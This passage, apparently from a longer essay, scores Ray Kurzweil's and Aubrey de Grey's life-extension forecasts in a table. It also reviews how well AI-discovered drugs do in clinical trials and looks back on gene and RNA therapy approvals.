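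A 2024 review of drugs that AI companies had helped to discover found that 80% to 90% passed their first trials, which mostly test safety, a higher rate than usual. About 40% passed the second stage, which tests whether a drug works, and that is close to the usual rate. The numbers were small, but the results suggest that AI had become good at designing safe molecules but was not much better than people at choosing which part of the body to target. By the end of 2025, no regulator had approved a drug for which AI had both found the target and designed the molecule.

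Kurzweil expects simulated trials to remove the delay. Regulators would need evidence that the simulations predict what happens in people, and at first only ordinary trials run alongside the simulations could provide it. Simulating decades of ageing is harder still, because nobody has decades of data on people who took rejuvenation treatments.

### Scoring the life-extension forecasts

In the table, "untestable" means that nobody met the forecaster's funding condition.

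| Forecast | Date implied | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, 2001: life expectancy grows by over a year per year | 2011 | Lapsed |
| Kurzweil, 2006: the same | About 2021 | Lapsed |
| Kurzweil, 2007: the same | Before mid-2022 | Lapsed |
| Kurzweil, 2008: the same | By 2023 | Lapsed |
| Kurzweil, 2013: the same | About 2028 | Open |
| Kurzweil, 2025: escape velocity | About 2032 | Open |
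| Kurzweil, 2006: robots the size of blood cells repair the body | About 2026, or 2031 for sophisticated ones | Open, with none in medical use |
| de Grey, mid-2000s: mice rejuvenated, given enough money | Within a decade | Untestable |
| de Grey, 2005 and 2006: even odds of first treatments or escape velocity, with good funding | 2030 to 2036 | Untestable |
| de Grey, 2018: even odds of decisive success in mice | Early 2023 | Lapsed |
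| de Grey, 2018: even odds of escape velocity | 2038 | Open |
| de Grey, 2021: the same | 2036 | Open |

"Untestable" is a lenient verdict for de Grey. It would change only if someone reached longevity escape velocity by 2036 without the funding he asked for, which would show that he had been too cautious. The forecasts he made in 2018 and 2021 are easier to hold him to because he gave even odds without repeating the funding condition.

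Kurzweil's open forecasts are less likely to come true than de Grey's because they leave less time. For his 2013 forecast to come true, the gain at 65 would have to become about nineteen times as large by 2028. Even a treatment that worked perfectly would need to finish its trials and reach millions of people before it could raise the national figures that much.

Kurzweil was more accurate about the technology he expected his second bridge to bring between 2016 and 2021. In 2017 American regulators approved the first therapy made from a patient's genetically altered immune cells, and in 2018 they approved the first drug that silences a gene through RNA interference. Both are close to what he described in 2006 and have helped people with serious diseases. But they did not slow ageing, and American life expectancy was lower in 2021 than in 2016, mostly because of the pandemic.
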